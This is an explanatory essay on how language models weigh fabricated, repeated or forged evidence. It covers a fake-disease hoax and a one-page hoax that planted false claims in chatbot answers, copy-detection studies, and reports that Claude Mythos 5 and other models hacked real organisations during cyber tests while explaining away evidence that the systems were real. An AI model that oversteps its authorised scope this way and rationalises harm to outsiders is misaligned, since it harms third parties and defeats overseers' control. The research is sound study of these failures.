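When asked to review papers and identify fabrications, o3 flagged 82% of the fabricated papers and 45% of the real ones. When asked only about fabrication, it flagged 98% and 84%, so it caught nearly all the fabricated papers by flagging most papers of both kinds. On this second task, o4-mini flagged more real papers than fabricated ones. GPT-4.1 flagged no papers, real or fabricated, when it also had to write a review.

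These models are old, and newer ones find more mistakes. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the errors in astrophysics and 64% in machine learning. Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and 44%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12% and 11%. Longer instructions helped Claude and Gemini a lot in both fields, but helped GPT-5.5 mainly in machine learning.

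The models were worst at finding errors in descriptions of cited astrophysics papers. No model working from the text alone found more than 22% of these errors, while a system that had to fetch and read the cited papers found 47%. The programming agent Claude Code could also have fetched the papers but never did.

Finding a planted error is different from recognising a fabricated study. A planted error usually contradicts something else in the paper or in the literature, but if GPT-5 invents all the numbers and keeps them consistent, there may be no contradiction to find.

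Genuine peer review also lets fabrications through. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined 100 invented references in 53 papers that NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, had accepted in 2025. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper, and they had presumably taken a well-formed reference as a sign that the author had read a real source. An agent that trusts a paper because it really did pass peer review may still be relying on invented references.

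### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested chatbots with a made-up disease she called bixonimania, which supposedly gave people sore eyes and pink eyelids from too much screen time. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts about it and then two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. According to aicentral, the lead author was the fictional Lazljiv Izgubljenovic of Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California.

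In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, the researcher says she also invented a university and an author for her papers because universities and researchers carry weight as sources. She left clues for anyone who read the papers. The author's name means roughly "lying loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the text states that the entire paper is made up.

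By April 2024, chatbots were treating bixonimania as a real disease. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, drawing on *Nature*'s report, quotes Microsoft's Copilot calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were responses to questions that named the disease, which makes them less surprising. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned her screen.

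According to *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers in India then cited the preprints in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which retracted their paper once the hoax came out. They can hardly have read the preprints. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation in a real journal made the chatbots treat the disease as better established. That is plausible, but she could not compare their answers with what they would have been without the citation.

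The case also doesn't show that the academic form fooled the chatbots, because she didn't test the blog posts alone, or preprints by an author without a university. She meant to follow the disease into the models' training data, but Copilot was repeating it within weeks of the first posts. That is very little time to train and release a model, so Copilot more likely found the pages through a web search.

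Names that sway a model when it reads a document may have no effect when it is trained on one. In an experiment described in *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on synthetic documents asserting false facts. They replaced the people and institutions in the documents with famous ones, believable fictional ones, or none. This made no difference to how much the models came to believe the claims.

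### A contest with one source

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain got a similar result with a document that didn't look official. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026) describes how he spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs". The article ranked him first, based on an invented 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that within a day, Gemini, Google's AI search summaries and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Claude was not.

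The article was false, but it was genuine in the sense used here, because Germain wrote it and published it under his own name. The bixonimania preprints were forged as well as false, since their author didn't exist. The chatbots repeated claims from both, but nobody had asked them whether the article or the preprints were genuine, so we can't tell from either case how well they would have answered that question.

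Both subjects were also chosen so that there would be nothing else to find. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody had ever searched for hot-dog-eating journalists, which made the topic easy to dominate. A chatbot that searches for such a subject finds one page and has nothing to compare it with. The two cases show that chatbots will often repeat the only available source as fact, but not how they would treat a planted page about diabetes, which would compete with thousands of others.

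One more source can be enough to change a chatbot's answer. After the BBC published Germain's story, an anonymous commenter on Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) reported that the chatbot Grok called the original hoax article a deliberate fake. This single comment is unverified, but the change is to be expected because Grok could now find an account of the hoax. Even with only the original article, chatbots could have truthfully said that Germain ranked himself first on his own website, which would have helped users judge how much to believe.

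Most business letters are about subjects as obscure as Germain's contest. If the furniture maker's agent could search the web for Harrow's new bank account, it would probably find nothing, or a page posted by whoever wrote the letter.

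## Supporting evidence and repeated reports

A careful fraudster might send the furniture maker's agent the Harrow invoice along with a letter from a bank confirming that Harrow Fittings holds the new account, and an email in which Harrow's sales director mentions the change of account. The three documents' agreement on every detail would be strong evidence if three people had written them separately, but one fraudster with a chatbot could write all three in a few minutes.

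### What agreement is worth

Suppose a report that Harrow has changed banks is three times as likely to appear if the change happened as if it didn't, so its likelihood ratio is 3. If three people find out about the change separately and each report it, the ratios multiply to 27, and a reader who started at even odds should be 96% sure. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, they would have appeared whether or not the first was right, so each has a ratio of 1. The combined ratio is still 3, and the reader should be only 75% sure.

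*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) recalls Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same newspaper to check it. It adds a case in which he buys two newspapers that both rely on one wire report. This is a better check than buying the same newspaper twice, but not as good as buying two newspapers with their own reporters.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated what such partly dependent reports are worth. In their model, a source is right about a yes-or-no question with probability *a*, and each of its reports reverses the source's answer with probability *e*. All the source's reports therefore share its mistakes, but each makes its own slips. They chose *a* and *e* so that a single report is always right 65% of the time, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 0.65 ÷ 0.35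 = 1.9. They then varied the dependence, meaning the correlation between two reports' being right. This is what three agreeing reports from one source are worth:

| Dependence | Worth in independent reports | Combined likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9 |

At a dependence of 0.3, the source is right 75% of the time. Even a thousand of its reports could only show what the source believes, so their combined ratio can't exceed 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3.

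Supporting documents can count against the document they support. Suppose that 5% of honest suppliers enclose a letter from their bank when they change accounts, and 25% of fraudsters do (both figures are invented). The letter then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.25 = 0.2, which lowers the chance that the invoice is genuine from 90% to 64%.

### Evidence written to support a false claim

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to made-up evidence for false claims. GPT-4.1 first wrote 4,800 false claims based on real news articles. A third were easy to see through, a third mixed true and false details, and a third stayed close to the article. GPT-4.1 then wrote three pieces of evidence for each claim and, over several rounds, criticised their authenticity and revised them.

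One claim was that a solar eclipse would disrupt phones and the internet across Latin America for several hours. The first draft of the evidence was a social media comment from someone who expected to be offline that day. After three rounds, it was a segment on Televisión Nacional de Chile in which local astronomers explained how the eclipse could affect satellites.

Seven models, counting one that the team ran both with and without reasoning, rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. The ratings were on average 93% higher with evidence from the third round than with no evidence, though percentages are hard to interpret on a scale that starts at 1. GPT-5's average for the hardest claims rose from 1.94 to 3.91, which is about half the length of the scale and a move from disbelief to belief.

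The first drafts had no such effect, and slightly lowered GPT-5's belief in the hardest claims, to 1.72. So GPT-5 distinguished good evidence from bad, but only by qualities that the rewriting could supply. A single refined piece raised its ratings by 85%, so it didn't need several pieces that agreed.

Reasoning made the model Qwen-turbo easier to persuade. Without evidence, its average belief in the hardest claims was about the same with reasoning (2.03) as without (2.09). With refined evidence, the average was 4.05 with reasoning and 3.36 without. Across all the claims, reasoning raised its belief by 23.1%. Wan and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model prioritizes coherence in the material it is given over its prior knowledge. This is plausible, but it rests on one model. The question also included an instruction to judge "based on the provided evidence", and reasoning may simply have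 made Qwen-turbo follow it more closely.

The team's further conclusion that larger models can be more gullible is doubtful. It rests on Qwen2.5-72B's final belief ratings being higher than those of the smaller Qwen2.5-32B, but the larger model's ratings were also higher at the start. On the hardest claims, the evidence raised the larger model's rating by 1.29 points and the smaller model's by 1.79.

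Changes in belief didn't always affect the models' advice. The team took 800 claims on which the evidence had already misled GPT-5 and asked it for related practical advice, such as whether to get vaccinated. The evidence changed the advice in 29% of cases.

### How much of the shift is a mistake

A reader who can't check anything should become somewhat more confident in a claim after seeing credible evidence for it. Wan and colleagues had two misinformation experts rate 200 pieces of the evidence without looking anything up, and the experts found 89.5% credible.

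Supporting evidence should raise the reader's confidence in a claim less when false claims often come with equally good evidence. Evidence that is easy to make up, such as the eighteen-page paper in the food delivery hoax, therefore proves less.

The experiment can't show whether the models moved too far, because it included no true claims with genuine evidence. A model that gave each piece of evidence the weight such evidence deserves on average would still have believed many of these claims. The shift is most clearly a mistake for the easy claims. GPT-5's average for these was 1.19 without evidence, so it had recognized nearly all of them as false, but the average rose to 2.86 with evidence. It is much less clear that GPT-5 was wrong to be persuaded of the hardest claims, which could differ from a real article in a single detail.

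The missing true claims also make the team's remedy hard to assess. Wan and colleagues argue that such evidence is hard to prove false but that its purpose is easier to recognise. They therefore had another model examine each piece of evidence first and prefix it with a warning about the intent behind it. When GPT-4.1 wrote the warnings, belief fell by 31.8% on average, and GPT-5's rating of the hardest claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81. When GPT-5 wrote them, that rating fell only to 3.37.

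But the team had told the model that wrote the warnings to issue one if the evidence implied that the claim was true, which genuine evidence for a true claim also does. In a check of whether models can recognise the intent, GPT-5 labelled about 99% of the evidence as supporting its claim, but this check tested whether it could recognise support, not deception. If the same procedure put a warning on the letter from Harrow's bank, it would do so even if the bank had written the letter. A fair test would also measure how much the warnings lower belief in true claims.

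### One report or ten copies

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, studied repetition with claims about people who don't exist, so that the models couldn't know the answer. A typical report was a single sentence under the name of an invented newspaper: "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima." The team had made some of the claims true in its imaginary world and others false. Four models had to say whether each claim was true. These are the shares of the 80 false claims that they accepted:

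| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Five copies | 55% | 78% | 100% | 86% |
| Ten copies | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three reports in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, and a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Ten copies, and the same note | 51% | 57% | 20% | 0% |

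The small models Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted a report far more often when it appeared three times than when it appeared once. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted nearly every report that appeared once, so copies could hardly raise its acceptance rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro also accepted reports more often when they appeared three times, but the increase was within the range of chance.

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones. The reports were their only evidence, so a low figure in the table shows that a model was wary, not that it could detect a lie. Llama 3.2 also rejected nearly all the single reports of true claims. The important result is how a model's answers change when the number of reports changes but the amount of evidence doesn't.

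That comparison is also slightly flawed, because identical wording is only weak evidence of copying when the reports are this short. Three journalists who had each looked up where Ta Tasken was born could easily write the same nine-word sentence. The clearest failure is that Llama 3.2 and phi4 were still persuaded when given a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story.

The number of outlets mattered at least as much as the number of reports. When all three copies came from the same newspaper, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Both models were also less likely to accept a claim with ten copies than with three. Attributing the three copies to Reuters, AP and BBC News lowered acceptance to 55% for phi4 and 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is sensible because three rivals would normally write their own stories, but the experiment doesn't show whether that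 is why acceptance fell.

When the models could also answer "unsure", phi4 did so for 68% of single reports but only 4% of cases with three copies of the same report. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unsure" for 89% of single reports, 41% of cases with three copies and none of the cases with reports in different words. Repetition led the models to believe reports they had reasonably doubted, so developers who let an agent answer "unsure" can't rely on it to keep doing so once it sees copies.

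People have a related tendency to believe statements they have seen before. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) traces research on this to a 1977 experiment by Hasher and colleagues, in which students rated 60 statements in three sessions two weeks apart, with some statements appearing more than once. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. This explanation doesn't fit Llama 3.2 well, because repetition by one newspaper had no effect on it.

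### Telling the model where reports came from

The note about the shared source worked only on the Gemini models, and its effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro was too strong. Three reports from one source deserve as much belief as one report, so the model's acceptance should have fallen from 76% to about 64%, but it fell to zero for both true and false claims. Metales and colleagues conclude that the model treats the note as a warning and doesn't count sources. Forcing the model to choose between true and false probably exaggerated the effect, because when it could answer "unsure", it did so for every claim that came with the note, much as it had for most single reports.

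A table listing each report's newspaper and the number of the wire story behind it, with no comment, worked about as well as the note on Gemini 2.5 Pro and better on Flash and Llama 3.2. The table didn't help phi4.

The note is only text, so a forger could write one. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models weigh evidence differently depending on its stated source, even when nothing verifies that statement. In the experiment with invented people, at least, a false note calling the copies independent didn't significantly raise any model's belief. Notes that lowered belief had a larger effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance dropped from 100% to 36% when it read that three differently worded reports were rewrites of one story. A saboteur could therefore use such a note to make an agent reject real news, so developers should have trusted software add the notes outside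 the documents.

A model can recognise that two reports share a source and still count them as independent evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested this with medical papers, because one clinical trial often leads to several. For example, the STRIVE trial of the migraine drug erenumab produced a main paper and a later analysis of the same patients, while ARISE was a separate trial. GPT-5.5 picked out the paper from the separate trial in all ten attempts, and did equally well with two other drug treatments. But when it was given the two STRIVE papers together and asked to weigh the evidence, it marked the later one as independent corroboration in all five attempts, and did the same with the other two treatments.

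The first task was easier, because GPT-5.5 knew that one of the two papers was independent and only had to choose which. The forecasting models had a similar advantage when they knew that exactly one of five news passages was fabricated. Labelling each paper with its trial and telling GPT-5.5 to group the evidence by trial reduced the mistake from four of five attempts to none in each of two further cases, and GPT-5.5 still gave credit to the independent trial. The experiment covered only a handful of treatments, and repeating a question five times doesn't add more treatments, but the remedy matches what human reviewers do. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, tells them to link all the reports of one study.

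Strong recent models can calculate the right probability if they know how dependent the reports are. Shao and colleagues gave four models two sources' reports and the exact values of *a* and *e*, then asked for a probability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.001 of the right answer in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave too much weight to agreement within a source. It counted a source's three reports as about 2.9 independent ones even when they were bound to agree.

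Shao and colleagues then added an instruction to use only the first report from each source. This helped Haiku when the reports were fully dependent, but made its answers worse when they were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly, but their answers got worse unless the reports were fully dependent, because the instruction made them ignore real evidence. Counting each source once is therefore right only when its reports are copies rather than separate observations.

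With the exact values, Opus and Sol each matched the answer based on them in all 998 cases. When the team replaced those values with a verbal description of the dependence, Opus matched that answer in only 319 cases and Sol in 435. An agent with a few documents in its context usually has less information than that, since it has to guess from the text whether the documents share a source at all.

### Removing the copies first

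Copying is common in real news. Metales and colleagues compared the five-word sequences in 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection it came from and so missed many copies. Of 150 matching pairs, 52 shared a news agency story, 40 came from papers with the same owner, and 22 shared other licensed material. There were 27 false matches, mostly due to standard text such as login pages.

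A developer could remove the copies before the model sees them. To test this, the team simulated a model that keeps learning from the news and had a second model judge which claims to accept. Each lie reached the judge through one original report and ten copies. The team then showed the judge only the earliest report in each group of linked copies. This cut the share of copied lies that the judges accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of truths by at most 4.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited least because it usually accepted the lie from the first report alone.

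Comparing wording can miss copies that have been rewritten. The detector linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of 600 articles that language models had rewritten. The team added a second test, which looks for new names, dates, numbers and quotations. A reporter who covers an event independently usually finds another witness or figure, while a rewrite mostly keeps those in the original. If fewer than 40% of such details are new, the test treats the article as a copy. It caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4 and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it caught only 17% of cases in which human journalists had worked from a shared source, because journalists tend to add details of their own.

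The team then inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and ran both detectors on them. These are the shares of claims that phi4 accepted as the judge:

| Claims | All reports shown | One report per chain |
|---|---|---|
| Lies in copied articles | 57% | 9% |
| Lies in rewritten articles | 67% | 14% |
| Lies in rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| Lies from colluding sources | 62% | 61% |
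| True claims | 51% | 49% |

The result for copied articles makes the detector look better than it is, because the same detector had identified those groups of copies. The rewrites are a fairer test because the team generated them separately. The drop in accepted true claims also depends on which model is judging. Llama 3.2's acceptance rate for true claims fell by 10 points, because repetition had been persuading it to accept those too.

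Giving the remaining reports to a judge is safer than counting them. In the simulation, a rule that accepted any claim with two separate chains accepted 57% of the copied lies. If the detector catches each copy 92% of the time, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 57%, and a missed copy looks like a second source. With twenty copies the chance would be 81%, so a liar can beat the rule by sending more copies.

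### Sources that collude

Removing copies did not help against collusion, in which two sources agree to tell the same lie but write their own accounts. On the real articles, the rule that required two chains accepted 99% of such lies. Neither account is a copy, and the two can differ as much as honest ones do. Metales and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

The Harrow documents are this kind of case. The fraudster would write the bank's letter in a banker's style and the director's email in a chattier one, with different details, so neither test would link them. Asking several agents for a second opinion may not help much either. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* points out that agents that share a model, a document collection or a tool can provide much less independent information than you would expect from their number.

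Metales and colleagues propose looking for signs that journalists use, such as common ownership, the timing of reports, and shared errors. A shared error can be strong evidence that one person wrote both documents. Suppose one writer in 100 misspells the name of Harrow's street in a particular way. Two separate writers would both do so in one of every 10,000 pairs of documents, while a single writer who repeats his mistakes would do so in one of every 100 pairs. Finding the misspelling in both the invoice and the bank's letter therefore makes the odds that one person wrote them 100 times higher, unless the bank copied the address from a form Harrow had filled in.

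Agreement on correct details is much weaker evidence of a common author, because honest writers agree on those too. The invoice, the letter and the email would also give the same account number whether Harrow or a fraudster had opened the account, so the matching numbers are no evidence of who opened it.

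## How a task in progress changes the agent's judgement

The other text in an agent's context, such as its instructions, its own notes and any records the company has supplied, can change how it judges a document like the Harrow invoice. In several experiments from 2026, a model that had noticed a problem stopped noticing it when the surrounding text changed, even though the evidence stayed the same.

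### A record with gaps

Companies often give a model a register to check documents against, but few registers are complete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested what a model does when the register is missing an entry. They used RFCs, the documents that set technical standards for the internet, because the RFC publisher keeps an exact index of which RFC replaced which.

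Four models judged short answers to questions about which RFC specified something on a given date. In 48 of the answers, the cited RFC was one that a newer RFC had already replaced. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both RFCs, but the team had removed any sentence that mentioned the replacement, so the judge had to infer it. The team counted an answer as caught only if the judge gave the replacement as the reason.

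In some runs the judge also received one line from an amendment record. When the record was complete, three judges caught all 48 outdated citations and the fourth caught 47, though a program that simply looked them up would have done as well. The team then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that for 24 of the outdated RFCs the line read "in force". This is how many of those 24 each judge caught:

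| Judge | Texts alone | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the record than without it, although it was given the same two texts both times. In 75 of the 77 misses under the "in force" line, the judge passed the answer without objection, so its verdict gave readers no hint that the texts suggested otherwise.

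Deferring to the record can be reasonable, but that depends on how complete the record is, and nobody had told the judges. Suppose the texts alone make it 20 to 1 that the newer RFC has replaced the older one, and that the record lists 99% of all replacements and no false ones (the figures are invented). An "in force" entry for the older RFC then multiplies the odds of replacement by 0.01, which lowers them to 1 to 5. If the record lists only half of all replacements, the entry multiplies the odds by 0.5, and they are still 10 to 1. Even at 1 to 5, there is a 17% chance that the citation is out of date, which a careful reviewer would mention.

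The true line "no replacement recorded" suppressed nearly as many catches as the false line "in force". The furniture maker could easily cause the same problem for its own agent. Suppose it keeps a list of suppliers with hacked email accounts, and the agent's context includes the line "Harrow Fittings: no incident recorded". That line would be true on the morning of the theft, but it could still stop the agent from questioning the new bank details.

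When the record was labelled an unverified note, or came with a warning that it was incomplete, every judge except Gemma again caught most of the replaced RFCs it had stopped catching, but false alarms also returned. The test included 48 older RFCs that a newer one had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly called 8 of these replaced when it had only the texts, none when it had the damaged record, and 8 again when the record came with the warning.

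The results fit two explanations. Shah and colleagues suggest that the judges switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, since a judge that weighed both would have no reason to flag more of the RFCs that the record had right. But a judge can't tell which RFCs those are. Once it learns that the record has gaps, "in force" becomes weaker evidence about every RFC, so a judge that weighed everything perfectly would also flag more of the updated ones.

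The judges' silence was partly due to the reply form, which made them choose their reasons from a fixed list that at first had no entry for a conflict between the record and the texts. When the team added one, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, so it could often detect the conflict. GPT-5.5 used it twice, Gemma three times and Claude never. Gemini reported these conflicts but didn't resolve them, and it caught none of the 24 outdated citations in that run. The supervisor in the forecasting experiments similarly noted doubts that rarely changed the forecast.

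The drop appeared again when the team deleted a second random half of the replacements, but the two halves overlap, so the result rests on 36 replacements in one collection. The judges' doubts were also fairly crude and seem to have depended on how alike the two RFCs looked, since the only updates they mistook for replacements had nearly identical titles. When a replacement had a new title, Gemma caught only 2 of 15 from the texts alone. A contract and its amendment often look nothing alike, so judges might have less doubt about contracts for a record to suppress.

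### When the description of the situation is wrong

An agent's instructions often describe its whole situation, including who it works for, the date and whether its actions have real effects. The agent usually can't check this description any more than it can check the invoice, but it uses the description to interpret everything else.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a piece of secret information in a fictional setting. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an error in the test environment, which another firm had built, left them connected to the real internet. Although false, the description was genuine because Anthropic had written it, believed it, and had the authority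 to instruct the models.

The assessment looks most closely at Claude Mythos 5, which took almost 1,900 actions in its run, some of which harmed outsiders. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, on its own, to a separate instance of Mythos 5 and asked whether it was evidence of a real system or a simulated one. These instances called 79% of the results evidence of a real system. In its written reasoning during the run, Mythos 5 clearly described three results, about 1%, as evidence of a real system.

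The two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The separate instances were answering a direct question, while the model in the run was working on its task and had no particular reason to comment on every result. It still described 72% of them as part of the simulation and left only 27% without comment. If the separate instances called 79% real, they called at most 21% anything else. So for at least half of all the results, the model in the run must have called the result simulated while a fresh copy of it called the same result real.

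Anthropic had also told the model in the run that it was in a simulation, which the fresh copies didn't know. The model was right to give this some weight. Test builders try to make their environments realistic (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026), so a realistic detail is weak evidence that an environment is real. But some details are much harder to fake than others. Suppose Anthropic's statement makes the odds 99 to 1 that the environment is simulated, and the model then finds something that only one simulation in 1,000 would include, such as a working copy of a large part of the internet. The odds are now about 10 to 1 that the environment is real.

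Mythos 5 described the simulation as remarkably elaborate and treated other companies' automatic security scanners as scripted parts of the exercise. A model that assumes a simulation can contain anything can explain away any evidence that it is wrong.

At one point the agent noticed that an obstacle "smells like the REAL internet", and it reasoned that its plan would not be acceptable if the internet was real. By its next action, it had concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the organisations vouching for the security of its connections, though they were genuine, and partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. Gemini had made the same mistake when it rejected news reports from after its training cutoff.

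### Doubts that faded during the work

Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Around action 70, shortly after committing to the harmful plan, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. The share stayed around 60% until about action 170 and dropped to about 15% by action 250. It later fell to almost zero and was still that low when the model carried out the plan, around action 1,400.

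Learning more about a simulation should make a reader surer that it is one. But most of what Mythos 5 was learning looked real to fresh copies of the same model, so it should have become less sure that the material was simulated.

The answers also shifted abruptly without any change outside the model. When a long run fills the context, software replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. After the second compaction, around action 1,690, the share of answers that acknowledged a possible real effect rose from almost zero to about 40%, then settled around 30%. Presumably something in the full context had kept that share low.

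Mythos 5's answers also depended on how Anthropic asked. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers normally, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. When it acknowledged some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it retracted the acknowledgement and said the environment was certainly simulated, and it stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate that the target was real from 5% to between 1% and 2% after being asked, although it had no new evidence about the target.

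### Changing the evidence in the transcript

Anthropic tested whether evidence influenced what Mythos 5 did by editing the transcript and letting the model continue from there. Some edits made the environment look more real, for example by adding information from a genuine security certificate, and others made it look more like a simulation.

Just before the model committed to the harmful plan, the edits that pointed to a real system increased how often it wrote that the target might be real, from about 11% of continuations to 88%. They did not noticeably change what it did. It acted outside the test environment in around 45% of continuations, whichever evidence it had seen.

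One blunt sentence worked much better. When Anthropic added a line to a tool result saying that the computer at the other end was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued with its original approach. But in 22% of the continuations, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

It is encouraging that the model stopped, but the sentence was the weaker evidence. Anyone who controlled the tool's output could have typed it, whereas faking a large part of the internet would take a great deal of work. A model that obeys explicit statements and explains away everything else can be misled as easily as it can be corrected, because a false statement that a real computer is a replica takes no more effort to write than a true one.

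Anthropic next tested whether the model kept going mainly because it had already started. It inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were within bounds, and varied how many of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the next decision:

| Turns since the reminder | Continuations in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

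Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth. The reminder was an instruction, not evidence, so the experiment directly shows only that an instruction has less effect as the work goes on. Models may also give less weight to earlier text regardless of what they have done since. Either way, if a payments agent is warned about changed bank details at the start of a long job, the warning could have little effect by the time the agent reaches the invoice.

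### A model that investigated and still got it wrong

The second model in the assessment, an internal research model, is a fairer comparison because it deliberately investigated whether the internet it could reach was real. It spent about 50,000 tokens on the question. In its experiments, the security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public storage site was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast.

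The model judged that 31% of this evidence pointed to a real system and 38% to a simulated one, and it found most of the rest ambiguous. A separate instance that saw the same pieces one at a time judged that 66% pointed to a real system. Both were considering whether the system was real, so the gap can't be explained by one of them being too occupied to address the question. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet, and it reached the same kind of conclusion in 75% of the replays.

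When Anthropic later asked the model whether it had been biased, the model agreed at least partly in every answer, and in 28% of them it switched to judging that the environment was real. The question pointed out the double standard, and models tend to agree with criticism, so these answers are weaker evidence of bias than they appear.

The model's original target had shut down partway through the task, so it could no longer do what Anthropic had asked. In another experiment, which comes closer to the cause, Anthropic added an instruction that allowed the model to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. With this instruction, the model always gave up within four turns from the point where it found its target gone. From the point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. Without permission to stop, the model could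 carry on only if it took the evidence to mean that everything was simulated.

An agent preparing payments has a reason to find an invoice convincing if preparing the payment is the only way to finish its job. For example, a furniture maker's software might accept "payment prepared" as a result but have no option for "could not confirm the account".

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In 89% of its answers, it correctly said that it had reached a real company's system, but it took the company to be part of the exercise because the two shared a name. Evidence that the company was real therefore made little difference. The model continued in 69% of the replays without added evidence and in 67% when it also saw a record showing that the company's web address was years old. A notice forbidding access cut this to 23%, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. As with a genuine invoice,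 establishing that the system was real did not settle whether the model had authority to act. When Anthropic asked who had given it permission, it always conceded that nobody had.

### What the model believed

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how well their conduct fits what their developers intend). It said the false instructions had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. A forum post from the same month, *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, objected that people needed better ways to think about a model's beliefs when its reasoning is motivated.

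By September Anthropic largely agreed. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed, and it now described the reasoning as biased and the conduct as reckless. The transcripts were the same as in July, but Anthropic had at first more or less accepted the model's explanations and had since tested them against what the model did when the evidence was different.

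Anthropic also used a tool that translates the model's internal numbers into words. For 44 of the 234 actions at which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tool's description included a sign that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's descriptions are sometimes false. The result can't settle whether the model still internally represented the environment as real or had stopped considering the question.

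Britain's AI Security Institute investigated another incident, which occurred in its own tests of Mythos 5. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a simulation of that test, the model often dismissed the people it was targeting as simulated, for unsound reasons. It frequently went ahead with attacks even in situations where, if asked directly, it said they would harm real people. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the rate of attacks didn't fall even when the Institute repeatedly edited the summary of the model's work so far to state clearly that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

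Mythos 5's faulty arguments all concluded that a real person was simulated, never the reverse. Random mistakes would have gone in both directions, so this looks like bias, but bias can come from expectation as well as from pressure to finish a task. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which may incline its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. That assumption would usually have been right during training, and the model may have applied the same base rate in a setting where it was badly wrong.

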